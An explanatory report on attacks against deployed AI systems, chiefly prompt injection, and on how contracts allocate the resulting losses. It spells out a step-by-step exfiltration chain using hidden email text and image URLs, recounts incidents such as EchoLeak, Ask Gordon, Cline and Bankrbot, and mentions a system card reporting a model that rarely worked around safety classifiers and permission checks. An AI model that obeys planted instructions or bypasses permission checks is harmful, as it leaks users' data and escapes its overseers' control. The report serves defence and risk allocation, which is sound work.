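# Prompt injection, data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in AI contracts

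## How AI systems are built and sold, and where attackers reach them

Prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion are four kinds of attack on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They exploit how a model takes in text or learns from examples, so they can succeed even when a system's passwords, servers and code are secure. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Model inversion means using a model's outputs or internals to reconstruct features of that data.

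Many organisations buy the AI they use, and several companies may have contributed to the product. When an attack causes a loss, the contract between buyer and seller largely determines who pays. Whether that allocation is sensible depends on how the system works and who could have stopped the attacker.

An imaginary insurer pays $200,000 a year for a claims assistant that reads claims sent by email and can approve small payments. The seller built the assistant on another company's language model. It fine-tuned that model, which means it trained the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case 50,000 of the insurer's past claims. The package also includes a fraud classifier, a separate, simpler model that the seller trained on the same claims.

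In this arrangement, the insurer is the customer, the seller is the provider, and the company that trained the underlying language model is the model developer. Some companies are both provider and model developer. Everyone else is an outsider, including the people who send in claims. Real supply chains can be longer. The scheme behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) divides 247 security objectives among five roles: these three, a cloud host and an "orchestrated service provider".

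### How a model turns input into output

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories. In its simplest form, the fraud classifier turns the details of a claim into numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, s. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1, so a score of 2.4 becomes a confidence of about 0.92 that the claim is fraudulent. Staff might review every claim with a confidence above 0.8. During training, a program compares the classifier's answers with the known outcomes of past claims and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which engineers call the loss. The loss tends to be lower on records the model trained on than on new ones, so confidence scores reveal some information about what was in the training data.

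A language model repeats a similar calculation many times. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1. After the words "The claim is", the model might assign 0.55 to "approved", 0.25 to "incomplete" and the remaining 0.20 to thousands of other tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Only some services return the token probabilities along with the words.

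A language model receives the provider's standing instructions, the insurer's documents and the claimant's email as one sequence of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

### The stages, and who controls them

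The model developer runs the initial training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the public internet. The developer chooses what to collect but does not control all of it, because a large dataset is often a list of links to other people's servers. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The developer then trains the model further on model answers and human ratings to curb unwanted output. The provider and the insurer can see little of this process. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide by security practitioners, model suppliers are typically not very open about their countermeasures, and a buyer can find it hard to get enough assurance.

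Fine-tuning divides control more evenly. The insurer holds the 50,000 claims and knows how it gathered them. The provider chooses the training method, can screen the records beforehand and can test the result. If the provider fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers, the developer is involved too, and OWASP AI Exchange treats responsibility for fine-tuning a hosted model as shared. Claimants also influence this stage, because they wrote much of what the claims contain. Someone who sent the insurer false claims three years ago may already have contributed training data to both models.

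Retrieval means looking up documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. For a new claim, the assistant might fetch the policy, earlier letters and the insurer's payment rules. The software collects the documents, splits them into passages and indexes them. When a query comes in, it adds the best-matching passages to the input. The insurer mostly decides which documents to include, while the provider builds the index and the search. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can put text in the model's input without using the system. OWASP AI Exchange warns that the index rarely enforces the access rights of the original files, so the assistant may fetch a passage that the person asking had no right to see.

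The input is whatever goes into a model when it is in use, though contracts define the word, often more broadly than in everyday speech. In the insurer's case, several parties write the input. The provider writes the system prompt, which is standing instructions that the software places ahead of everything else. The insurer's staff add questions and settings. The claimant writes the email, which the model may process before anyone at the insurer has opened it.

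The system outputs text from the language model and a score from the classifier. The provider decides whether software checks the text first and how much of the output to pass on. For instance, staff might see a confidence of 0.92 or only a red flag. The insurer decides who sees the output, and if it lets the assistant reply to claimants directly, outsiders can send repeated messages and study the answers.

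The last stage is action. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. The claims assistant is an agent because the provider's software turns some of its outputs into payments. The provider builds that connection, while the insurer sets the payment limit and decides whether a person must confirm payments. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), grades autonomy from L0, where the system only gives information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. An assistant that pays small claims while staff handle only the exceptions would be at L4. At that level, CoSAI divides accountability for the agent's behaviour between the application developer (here, the provider) and the supplier of the agent platform, and the customer remains accountable for the limits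 it set.

This division of control applies when the insurer buys a finished application. It could instead rent access to a model and build the assistant itself, or run a model on machines it controls. Either choice would give it more control and more work. In CoSAI's scheme, the buyer of a finished application has no duties for the underlying model. On a managed platform, the customer designs the application and its safety systems and has to evaluate the models it picks. With self-hosting, the customer is responsible for nearly every layer above the infrastructure. The buyer of a finished application still has to select the training data, which matters a good deal for the insurer. Products also mix these arrangements. The language model might run on the developer's servers and the fraud classifier on the provider's, so OWASP AI Exchange advises recording responsibilities for each component.

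### Where the four attacks fall

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal and the access required. They also record how much the attacker knows about the model, from everything ("white-box") to almost nothing ("black-box"). NIST said it would update the taxonomy every year, but its website still lists the March 2025 edition as final.

The taxonomy lists three attacker goals that apply to any AI system. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system properly, an attack on integrity makes it perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, and an attack on privacy obtains restricted information. For systems that generate content, a fourth goal is misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system will produce. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, or a resource the model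 will take in, such as a web page. The most limited form of access is query access, the ability to send inputs and see the outputs.

| Attack | Stage | Main goals | Access needed | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Use | Integrity, availability, privacy, misuse | Query access | A user types instructions that override the provider's |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Integrity, availability, privacy | Control of a resource the model takes in | An emailed claim contains hidden instructions |
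| Training-data poisoning | Training | Integrity, availability | Control of some training data | False records sit among the 50,000 claims, or planted text in the developer's web data |
| Membership inference | Use | Privacy | Query access | Someone tests whether a given person's claim was among the 50,000 |
| Model inversion | Use | Privacy | Query access or the model's parameters | Someone reconstructs what claims of a certain kind look like |

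The system's main user carries out a direct prompt injection, while a third party carries out an indirect one, often with the main user as the victim. Poisoning can also span two stages. A backdoor is misbehaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. To use one, the attacker must first plant the training data and later get the trigger into an input.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss model inversion under data reconstruction, and their taxonomy's index has no entry for the term. They describe the result of an inversion attack as a representative of a class, roughly a typical member, which reveals less than an actual record would. The index does have an entry for training-data extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to reproduce passages of its training data word for word or nearly so. Extraction is probably the greater worry for the insurer's language model,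 since a passage from a real claim could include a name and a diagnosis.

Prompt injection and poisoning change what the system does, while membership inference and model inversion reveal what it learned. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks that run from data to model, such as poisoning, and attacks that run from model to data, such as membership inference, inversion and extraction. The categories overlap somewhat in practice, because prompt injection can also leak information, though typically information the assistant can look up at that moment, such as another claimant's file. One type of attack can also make another more effective, as in research cited by Wang and Luan in which poisoning made a model significantly more vulnerable to membership inference.

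How much a privacy attack matters depends on the data. OWASP AI Exchange counts membership inference as a threat only where belonging to the training set is sensitive, and gives the example of a training set of criminals. The insurer's 50,000 claims could easily qualify. If the insurer sells disability cover, knowing that someone filed a claim suggests something about that person's health.

Sources differ slightly on who can prevent each attack. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue within the company's Secure AI Framework, lists "model creators", meaning anyone who trains a model, as the only party able to mitigate data poisoning. For prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data, which includes membership inference, it lists both creators and "model consumers", meaning anyone who builds products with a model. The provider is both, since it trained the fraud classifier and built the assistant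 on someone else's language model. The insurer is neither, but it supplied the claims, and CoSAI would hold it responsible for its choice of training data. Google's list seems too simple for poisoning through those 50,000 records, because the insurer is well placed to spot a fake claim in its own files.

CoSAI examines a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal data from a connected database, and identifies four accountable parties. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud or platform provider is accountable for the isolation that contains the damage, and the application developer for input checks and data access controls. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and responding to the incident. CoSAI's principle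 is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. This helps determine who must fix what, but not who pays, since four parties can each have failed at their own task and contributed to the same loss.

### The vocabulary of the contract

The contract governs payment, and five of its terms matter most. OWASP AI Exchange tells organisations that do not train their own models to check what their licences, warranties and contracts provide about poisoned or confidential training data.

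- A disclaimer is a term by which a party refuses responsibility for a stated kind of failure or loss.
- A warranty is a promise that something about the product is true or will remain true, and the other party can claim compensation if it proves false.
- An indemnity is a promise to pay the other party's losses from a stated kind of claim, such as a lawsuit by people whose data leaked.
- A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other under the contract, often set at a year's fees.
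- Consequential loss is loss that follows from a failure indirectly, such as the business an insurer loses after news of a breach, although lawyers dispute where direct loss ends.

Suppose emails with hidden instructions lead the assistant to approve 300 false claims of $2,000 each before anyone notices. The insurer loses $600,000. If the provider is liable and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the insurer recovers at most $200,000 and bears at least $400,000 of the loss. If a valid disclaimer covers prompt injection, the insurer recovers nothing from the provider.

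## What prompt injection is and how it reaches a deployed model

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022 and refers to text that makes a model follow an attacker instead of its operator or user. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed it, even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. The next day the programmer Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that companies were building products the same way, by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. That same week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the US president.

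In those early cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The researchers found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, acted on web page text that the person viewing the page couldn't see. Emails, social media posts, shared code and images could carry instructions too. The researchers noted that, compared with planting a backdoor, the attack takes little technical skill, little money and almost no knowledge of the model.

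### What the term covers

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to defeat the model's own rules, for example by inventing a scenario in which they do not apply. It needs only a user and a model. Prompt injection sets one person's instructions against another's, so it needs an application in which somebody, such as the insurer, has already instructed the model. Not all writers keep to this distinction. Greshake and colleagues count getting round content restrictions as prompt injection, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, lists a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among its examples of prompt injection. Anyone who meets the term in a contract should check which meaning the drafter intended.

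An ordinary wrong answer involves no attacker. If the claims assistant misreads a policy and pays for flood damage that the policy excludes, the insurer has lost money to an error. An attack can cause the same improper payment, so the two can look identical from outside, and usually only a record of the full input can show which happened. A claimant who lies about the damage is not injecting a prompt, because the lie would work on a human claims handler too. That distinction is thin, however, because the lie and the injected order both reach the model as text that makes the word "approved" more likely.

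Attackers can also alter a classifier's input to change the label it assigns, which security researchers call evasion. The fraud classifier gave the repair claim a score of 2.4, for a confidence of 0.92. If the claimant splits the repair bill into two smaller claims and each scores 1.3, the confidence for each is 0.79, just under the 0.8 at which staff review a claim. The attack works only by changing the score, since a classifier of this kind cannot follow instructions.

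One incident from 2026 is a borderline case of prompt injection. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders had briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official, after instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant spread on Telegram. In one video, a hacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the target's account. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that seems right, because nobody overrode the assistant's instructions. Meta had connected a chatbot to its account recovery process and let it skip most of the steps.

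### Instructions and data in one sequence

The model receives the system prompt and the claimant's email as one sequence, so nothing in its calculation marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. Suppose a claim lacks a receipt, and after the words "The claim is" the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to "incomplete" and 0.05 to "approved". Hidden instructions in the email enter the same calculation and could reverse those probabilities without any software malfunction. Developers train models to give more weight to the system prompt than to text in an email, but that training only shifts the probabilities.

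Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language most websites use to query their databases, and a carelessly written site builds a query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the site's command and begin a new one, perhaps to delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site sends the command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains.

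Willison at first hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already sold a model with separate fields, and that it still followed instructions placed in the data field. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that separating the two was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the models then available.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two misleads experienced developers. A parameterised query enforces a distinction that a database already makes between commands and values, but a language model makes no such distinction, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate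 prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit the damage.

This is a judgement about current models rather than a proof, since a future design might keep instructions and data apart. David C does see one useful parallel in the history of SQL injection, which emerged in the late 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. Safe methods became the default only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and the NCSC fears a similar wave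 of breaches.

### From an emailed claim to a data leak

If the insurer's assistant can search the claims files and send routine replies, an attacker could steal data without a password or any contact with the insurer's staff.

1. The attacker emails a claim for a cracked windscreen. Below the ordinary text are further sentences, addressed to the assistant, in white letters on a white background. A person sees blank space, but the software that extracts the text ignores its colour.
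2. The provider's software places the email in the model's input, after the system prompt and alongside the claimant's policy and the insurer's payment rules.
3. The model generates its next tokens from the whole sequence. In place of a summary of the windscreen claim, it outputs a request to search the files for recent disability claims.
4. The provider's software runs the search with the assistant's access rights, which cover every claimant, and adds the results to the model's input.
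5. The model writes the names and diagnoses into a reply, and the software sends it to the attacker.

If a staff member had to approve each reply, the attack might fail at the last step. Images offer a less visible way to send the data out. An assistant's answer can include the web address of a picture, and the model can put data in that address. When the staff member's device loads the picture, which requires no click, it sends the full address, including the data, to the server that hosts the picture.

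The theft works only if the assistant has access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) he expected the same problem in any system that has all three. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft, but most of a claims assistant's job is to read outsiders' emails, consult files and answer people, so the insurer would lose part of what it bought.

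Other kinds of loss require less: the 300 false payments would need only a planted email and an assistant with the power to pay. An attack can even work through an assistant that can only talk to its user. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested the assistant of bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They transferred €0.02 to an account and wrote instructions in the payment's description field. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the software fetched the description with the rest of the records, and the assistant could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. A bank has little control over who sends its customers money, and the insurer has similarly little control over who emails it claims.

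### Planted documents and saved memory

The emailed claim takes effect when the assistant processes it, but a document in a retrieval collection can take effect much later. Suppose the windscreen claimant attaches a repair estimate containing hidden instructions, and the insurer files it with thousands of others. An attacker who can guess what staff are likely to ask can word a passage to match. Months later, a staff member working on an unrelated claim asks about typical repair costs, the search returns that passage, and the hidden instructions enter the model's input. Greshake and colleagues warned that this could happen even to an offline model that searches only an organisation's own documents.

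Some agents also save notes from one session for use in the next. A planted instruction can direct the model to save the instruction itself as a note. The agent's software then adds that note to the input of each new session, even if the insurer has deleted the original email. Greshake and colleagues described this in 2023 and noted that a memory shared between applications could carry the instruction from one to another.

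Researchers have since tested the risk on commercial products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four demonstrations against AI agents from a ten-day period in July 2026, one of which involved poisoned memory. That November, the security firm NebuSec demonstrated an attack on Muse, Meta's personal agent. According to *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026), the page could copy a user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server and alter them without an approval prompt, even though Meta had built a monitoring layer to check everything the agent sent out. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed the weaknesses before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes.

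Security writers often call this kind of planting "poisoning", so it is easily confused with training-data poisoning. A planted document or note changes what the model reads but not its weights, so the misbehaviour stops once someone finds and deletes the text. Training on bad data changes the weights themselves, and deleting the records afterwards does not undo the effect. If the provider later fine-tunes the model on the insurer's stored claims, a passage planted for retrieval becomes training data as well.

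### Flaws that researchers found in Copilot and Ask Gordon

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. After studying it for about three months, the security startup Aim Security told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let an outsider extract confidential data by sending an employee one email. The attacker needed no account at the company, and Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents. Instructions hidden in the email then caused the model to put sensitive details into the web address of an image, which the employee's program loaded automatically. The attacker also instructed Copilot not to cite the email as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would at most have noticed what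 looked like a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click". The employee only had to use Copilot in the normal course of work, not follow a suspicious link or open an attachment. Training staff to recognise dubious emails would therefore have helped little. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, a filter for links and a list of permitted web domains, and Aim's researchers got past all three.

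Microsoft took five months to repair EchoLeak, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). It attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and completed the work on its own servers. Customers had no public warning until Aim published its findings on 11 June, and they could not have corrected the flaw themselves. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that any attacker used it. In their title, they call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair in the sense that it worked on a product in commercial use, but it had no known victim. The basic method was not new, as Willison had already seen similar data theft in a dozen products. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an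 AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records a later data-stealing flaw in Copilot that worked through a specially built link. Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

Ask Gordon is the assistant built into Docker, software that packages programs so that they run the same way on any computer. The text planted to exploit it, unlike the text in EchoLeak, sat in Docker Hub, Docker's public catalogue of those packages. *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker* (Cohen, 2025) describes how researchers at the firm Pillar Security put a short pointer in the description of a package there. When a user asked for a description of that package, the assistant fetched further instructions from the researchers' server, used its own tools to collect the user's build records, and sent them to that server along with the chat history, all without asking for permission.

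Cohen notes that restricting the assistant to approved websites would not have kept the damaging text out, because it was in Docker's own catalogue. The user had typed a harmless question, and the damaging text came from a service that the provider ran and that strangers could write to.

Another firm, Noma Labs, found a second flaw and named it DockerDash. The malicious instructions were in a package's metadata, the descriptive labels attached to it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon*, the assistant passed these instructions to the software connecting it to its tools, and that software carried them out without checking their source. An attacker could run code of their choosing in the cloud and command-line versions. The desktop assistant had read-only access, which was still enough to steal data. The exposed information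 included installed tools, configuration details and the layout of the victim's network (The Hacker News, 2026).

Docker fixed the flaw Pillar found in version 4.50.0 of its desktop software, released on 6 November 2025, which also addressed DockerDash. SecurityWeek reported that Ask Gordon now requires the user's explicit confirmation before it runs its tools. Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once, whereas Docker's desktop users had to install the new version. Docker issued no formal vulnerability number for Pillar's finding because Ask Gordon was still a beta, or test, release.

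### Attacks with real victims

Outsiders have also used prompt injection against people who had not agreed to a test. Cline is an AI tool for programmers, and its maker used an AI assistant to sort the bug reports that the public files on the website GitHub. In February 2026 an attacker wrote instructions into the title of one report. The assistant followed them, and the attacker obtained the credential needed to publish new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the tool also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the machine. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The researcher Adnan Khan had reported the weakness to Cline, got no response and published it on 9 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the unauthorised release to 17 February.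 The affected programmers had given the sorting assistant no input and had only installed a product whose maker used one.

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to make a trading bot transfer cryptocurrency. The bot, Bankrbot, makes transfers on request and could draw on a wallet belonging to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes how a user of the social network X reportedly asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankrbot. The decoded message was an order to transfer 3 billion tokens, then worth about $200,000 (another report gives $150,000), and Bankrbot carried it out. The attacker typed directly to Grok, but the injection into Bankrbot was indirect because the order arrived in another model's output.

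Bankrbot's developer said that an earlier version had blocked replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but that a rewrite had dropped the block. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker offered to return 80% of the money. A group representing the token's holders said the offer came only after they had obtained the attacker's personal details. If the remaining 20% is never returned, the permanent loss will be between $30,000 and $40,000.

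Evidence from the second half of 2026 points to more attempts and demonstrations, but not yet to a confirmed large loss. In July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The text is proof of an attempt, but not that any agent paid. In November researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tricked agents into transferring users' funds, in experiments where nobody lost money. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading models they tested bypassed policies that users had set and lifted their spending caps.

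A case from December 2026 is harder to classify because the injected text came from a cloud provider. A developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some requests began returning a block of English text instead of the usual answer. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text told the agent to send back the computer's login name and internet address, the agent's current task and the instructions it was working under. Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data. The connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain, so the usual authenticity check would have passed the message.

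## Defences against prompt injection and how well they hold

Some defences against prompt injection make a model less likely to follow planted text, and others limit the damage when it does. Most products need both. Better training reduces the chance that the claims assistant acts on a hidden order to pay a false claim, but nobody has reduced it to zero. If the assistant has no connection to the payment system, it cannot pay anyone even if it follows the order.

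### Lowering the chance that an attack works

An input filter checks text before the model acts on it. The filter is usually a second model, trained on known attacks, that scores each email or document and blocks anything above a threshold. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 emailed claims a day and one contains an injection. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest claims will usually flag the attack, but it will also flag about ten honest claims a day. Staff may stop taking the flags seriously, but if the provider raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, more attacks get through. An attacker can also reword the text until its score drops.

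Two simpler methods change only the input. In "spotlighting", the provider's software puts special characters around or throughout the email, and the system prompt tells the model to treat the marked text as material to work on. In "sandwiching", the software repeats the user's request after the email, so that the planted instructions no longer come last. Neither method guarantees that the model will give the markers or the repeated request priority over the planted instructions.

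Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a web page that contradicts the user, and the model is rewarded for putting the system prompt first, the user second and retrieved material last. This works better when the attacker is the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. This is probably because documents often contain requests the model should deal with. A claimant's letter asking the insurer to use a new postal address is an instruction in untrusted text, and an assistant that ignored all such requests would be of little use.

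*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that prompt-based defences and fine-tuning offer no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. These defences still have some value, since an attack that fails 99 times in 100 is harder to carry out than one that always works, but a provider should plan for some attacks to succeed.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

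Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The theft that began with a windscreen claim worked because the assistant could search every claimant's file. If the provider's software adds the sender's policy number to every search, the database returns only that person's records. The model may still output a request for recent disability claims, but the search will return no results.

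The software, not the system prompt, has to enforce such a limit. Models sometimes get round restrictions even without an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, reports that when the company monitored its internal use, it found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model launched further agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to complete the user's task.

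Asking a person to confirm each action can stop an attack at the last step if the person sees the action itself. A claims handler should see the amount and receiving account recorded in the payment software, because an attacker who controls the model's output can also control its summary. Confirming every payment can also use up most of the saving from automation. If the assistant proposes 300 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes ten hours. The insurer would probably confirm only large or unusual payments, which leaves the small ones open to attack.

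Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, now uses a classifier by default to block potentially dangerous actions. Separate filters, which the company calls probes, inspect the material that tools return before the model acts on it. Anthropic points out that an attack would have to defeat both layers. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, the pair would miss 1%. But an attack unlike anything in the training data might well get past both.

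OpenAI added an "Elevated Risk" label to ChatGPT in February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The label warns users before they take potentially dangerous actions, which may make them more careful, but it does not block anything.

Blocking outbound channels makes stolen data harder to send. The provider can stop the insurer's screens from loading pictures from outside addresses and can restrict the websites that the assistant's tools may contact. The EchoLeak attack got past a list of permitted domains, so even a short list needs testing. The insurer cannot close one channel, because the attacker is a claimant and the assistant is supposed to reply to claimants. Restricting the content of those replies would help. For example, the model could choose among ten standard letters while ordinary software fills in the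 name and claim number.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

A stricter approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed using one model to plan and act and another to read. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to check a windscreen claim and pay it if it is under $500.

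1. A "privileged" model receives the staff member's request but not the claimant's email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language: open the email, extract the amount, look up the policyholder's bank account in the policy file, and pay if the amount is below $500.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as 420, and the interpreter stores it as the amount.
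4. The interpreter attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. It states where the value came from and who may read it. The amount came from the claimant's email and the account number from the insurer's own file.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the proposed call and the capabilities of the values in it, and returns "allow" or "deny". One policy might deny any payment to an account number that came from an email.

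Hidden instructions in the email reach only the quarantined model. They might make it return 499 instead of 420, but they cannot start a search for disability claims, because the program contains no such step. The design resembles a parameterised query in this respect.

The capabilities deal with an attack that using two separate models would not stop. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, isolation protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still manipulate the data in a correctly chosen action. If the program took the account number from the email, the attacker could supply their own, and the payment step would otherwise look normal. The policy in the last step would refuse the payment.

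CaMeL does not check whether the email's contents are true. A claimant can still get the quarantined model to return 499, but gains no more by this than by lying about the bill. If the program shows staff a summary of the email, that summary can also carry a phishing message, as in the attack on bunq's assistant. People also have to write the policies, and a badly chosen rule can let data out through a step that the interpreter allows.

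Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, travel and banking tasks using tools that sometimes return data containing planted instructions. AgentDojo measures how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed, since an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks and kept task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a modest loss of usefulness but much better security than spotlighting, sandwiching or tool filtering, which switches off the tools a task does not need.

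The loss of usefulness probably varies a great deal with the work. The privileged model has to write its program without reading the documents, so it does well when the request already implies the steps. A request to "deal with whatever the claimant is asking for" is much harder because the steps depend on the claimant's email, and much of claims handling is like this. Strict policies will also block some legitimate actions or refer them to a person. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

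Two designs from the autumn of 2026 build on CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to systems in which several agents pass work to one another. In its example, one agent queries a database and another coordinates the work, and each treats what it receives through its tools as untrusted data. A similar rule might have stopped Bankrbot from sending money after reading Grok's reply. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before the plan runs. CaMeL applies its policies to each tool call as it comes up, whereas a temporal rule could require that a fraud check precede every payment, or that every rejected claimant eventually receive a letter.

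Simpler restrictions may be enough for narrower products. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They therefore examine what useful agents developers can build under deliberate limits. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, they argue, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one of their patterns, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, a separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted answer. If the insurer used this second pattern to sort claims, allowing only the answers "glass", "water", "theft" or "other", hidden text in one claim could cause that claim to be misclassified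 but could not affect the next.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defence that does well against a fixed list of known attacks can still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each published defence they tested and bypassed most of them, including some that had looked strong in their designers' own tests. Real attackers can adapt in the same way, because they can spend months probing a product after its release.

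This result matters less for CaMeL than for filters, markers and training. An adaptive attacker searches for wording that the defence handles badly, but no wording in the email can add a step to a program that CaMeL's privileged model has already written. The attacker would have to look for a mistake in the interpreter or a gap in the policies, and programmers can correct either once they know about it.

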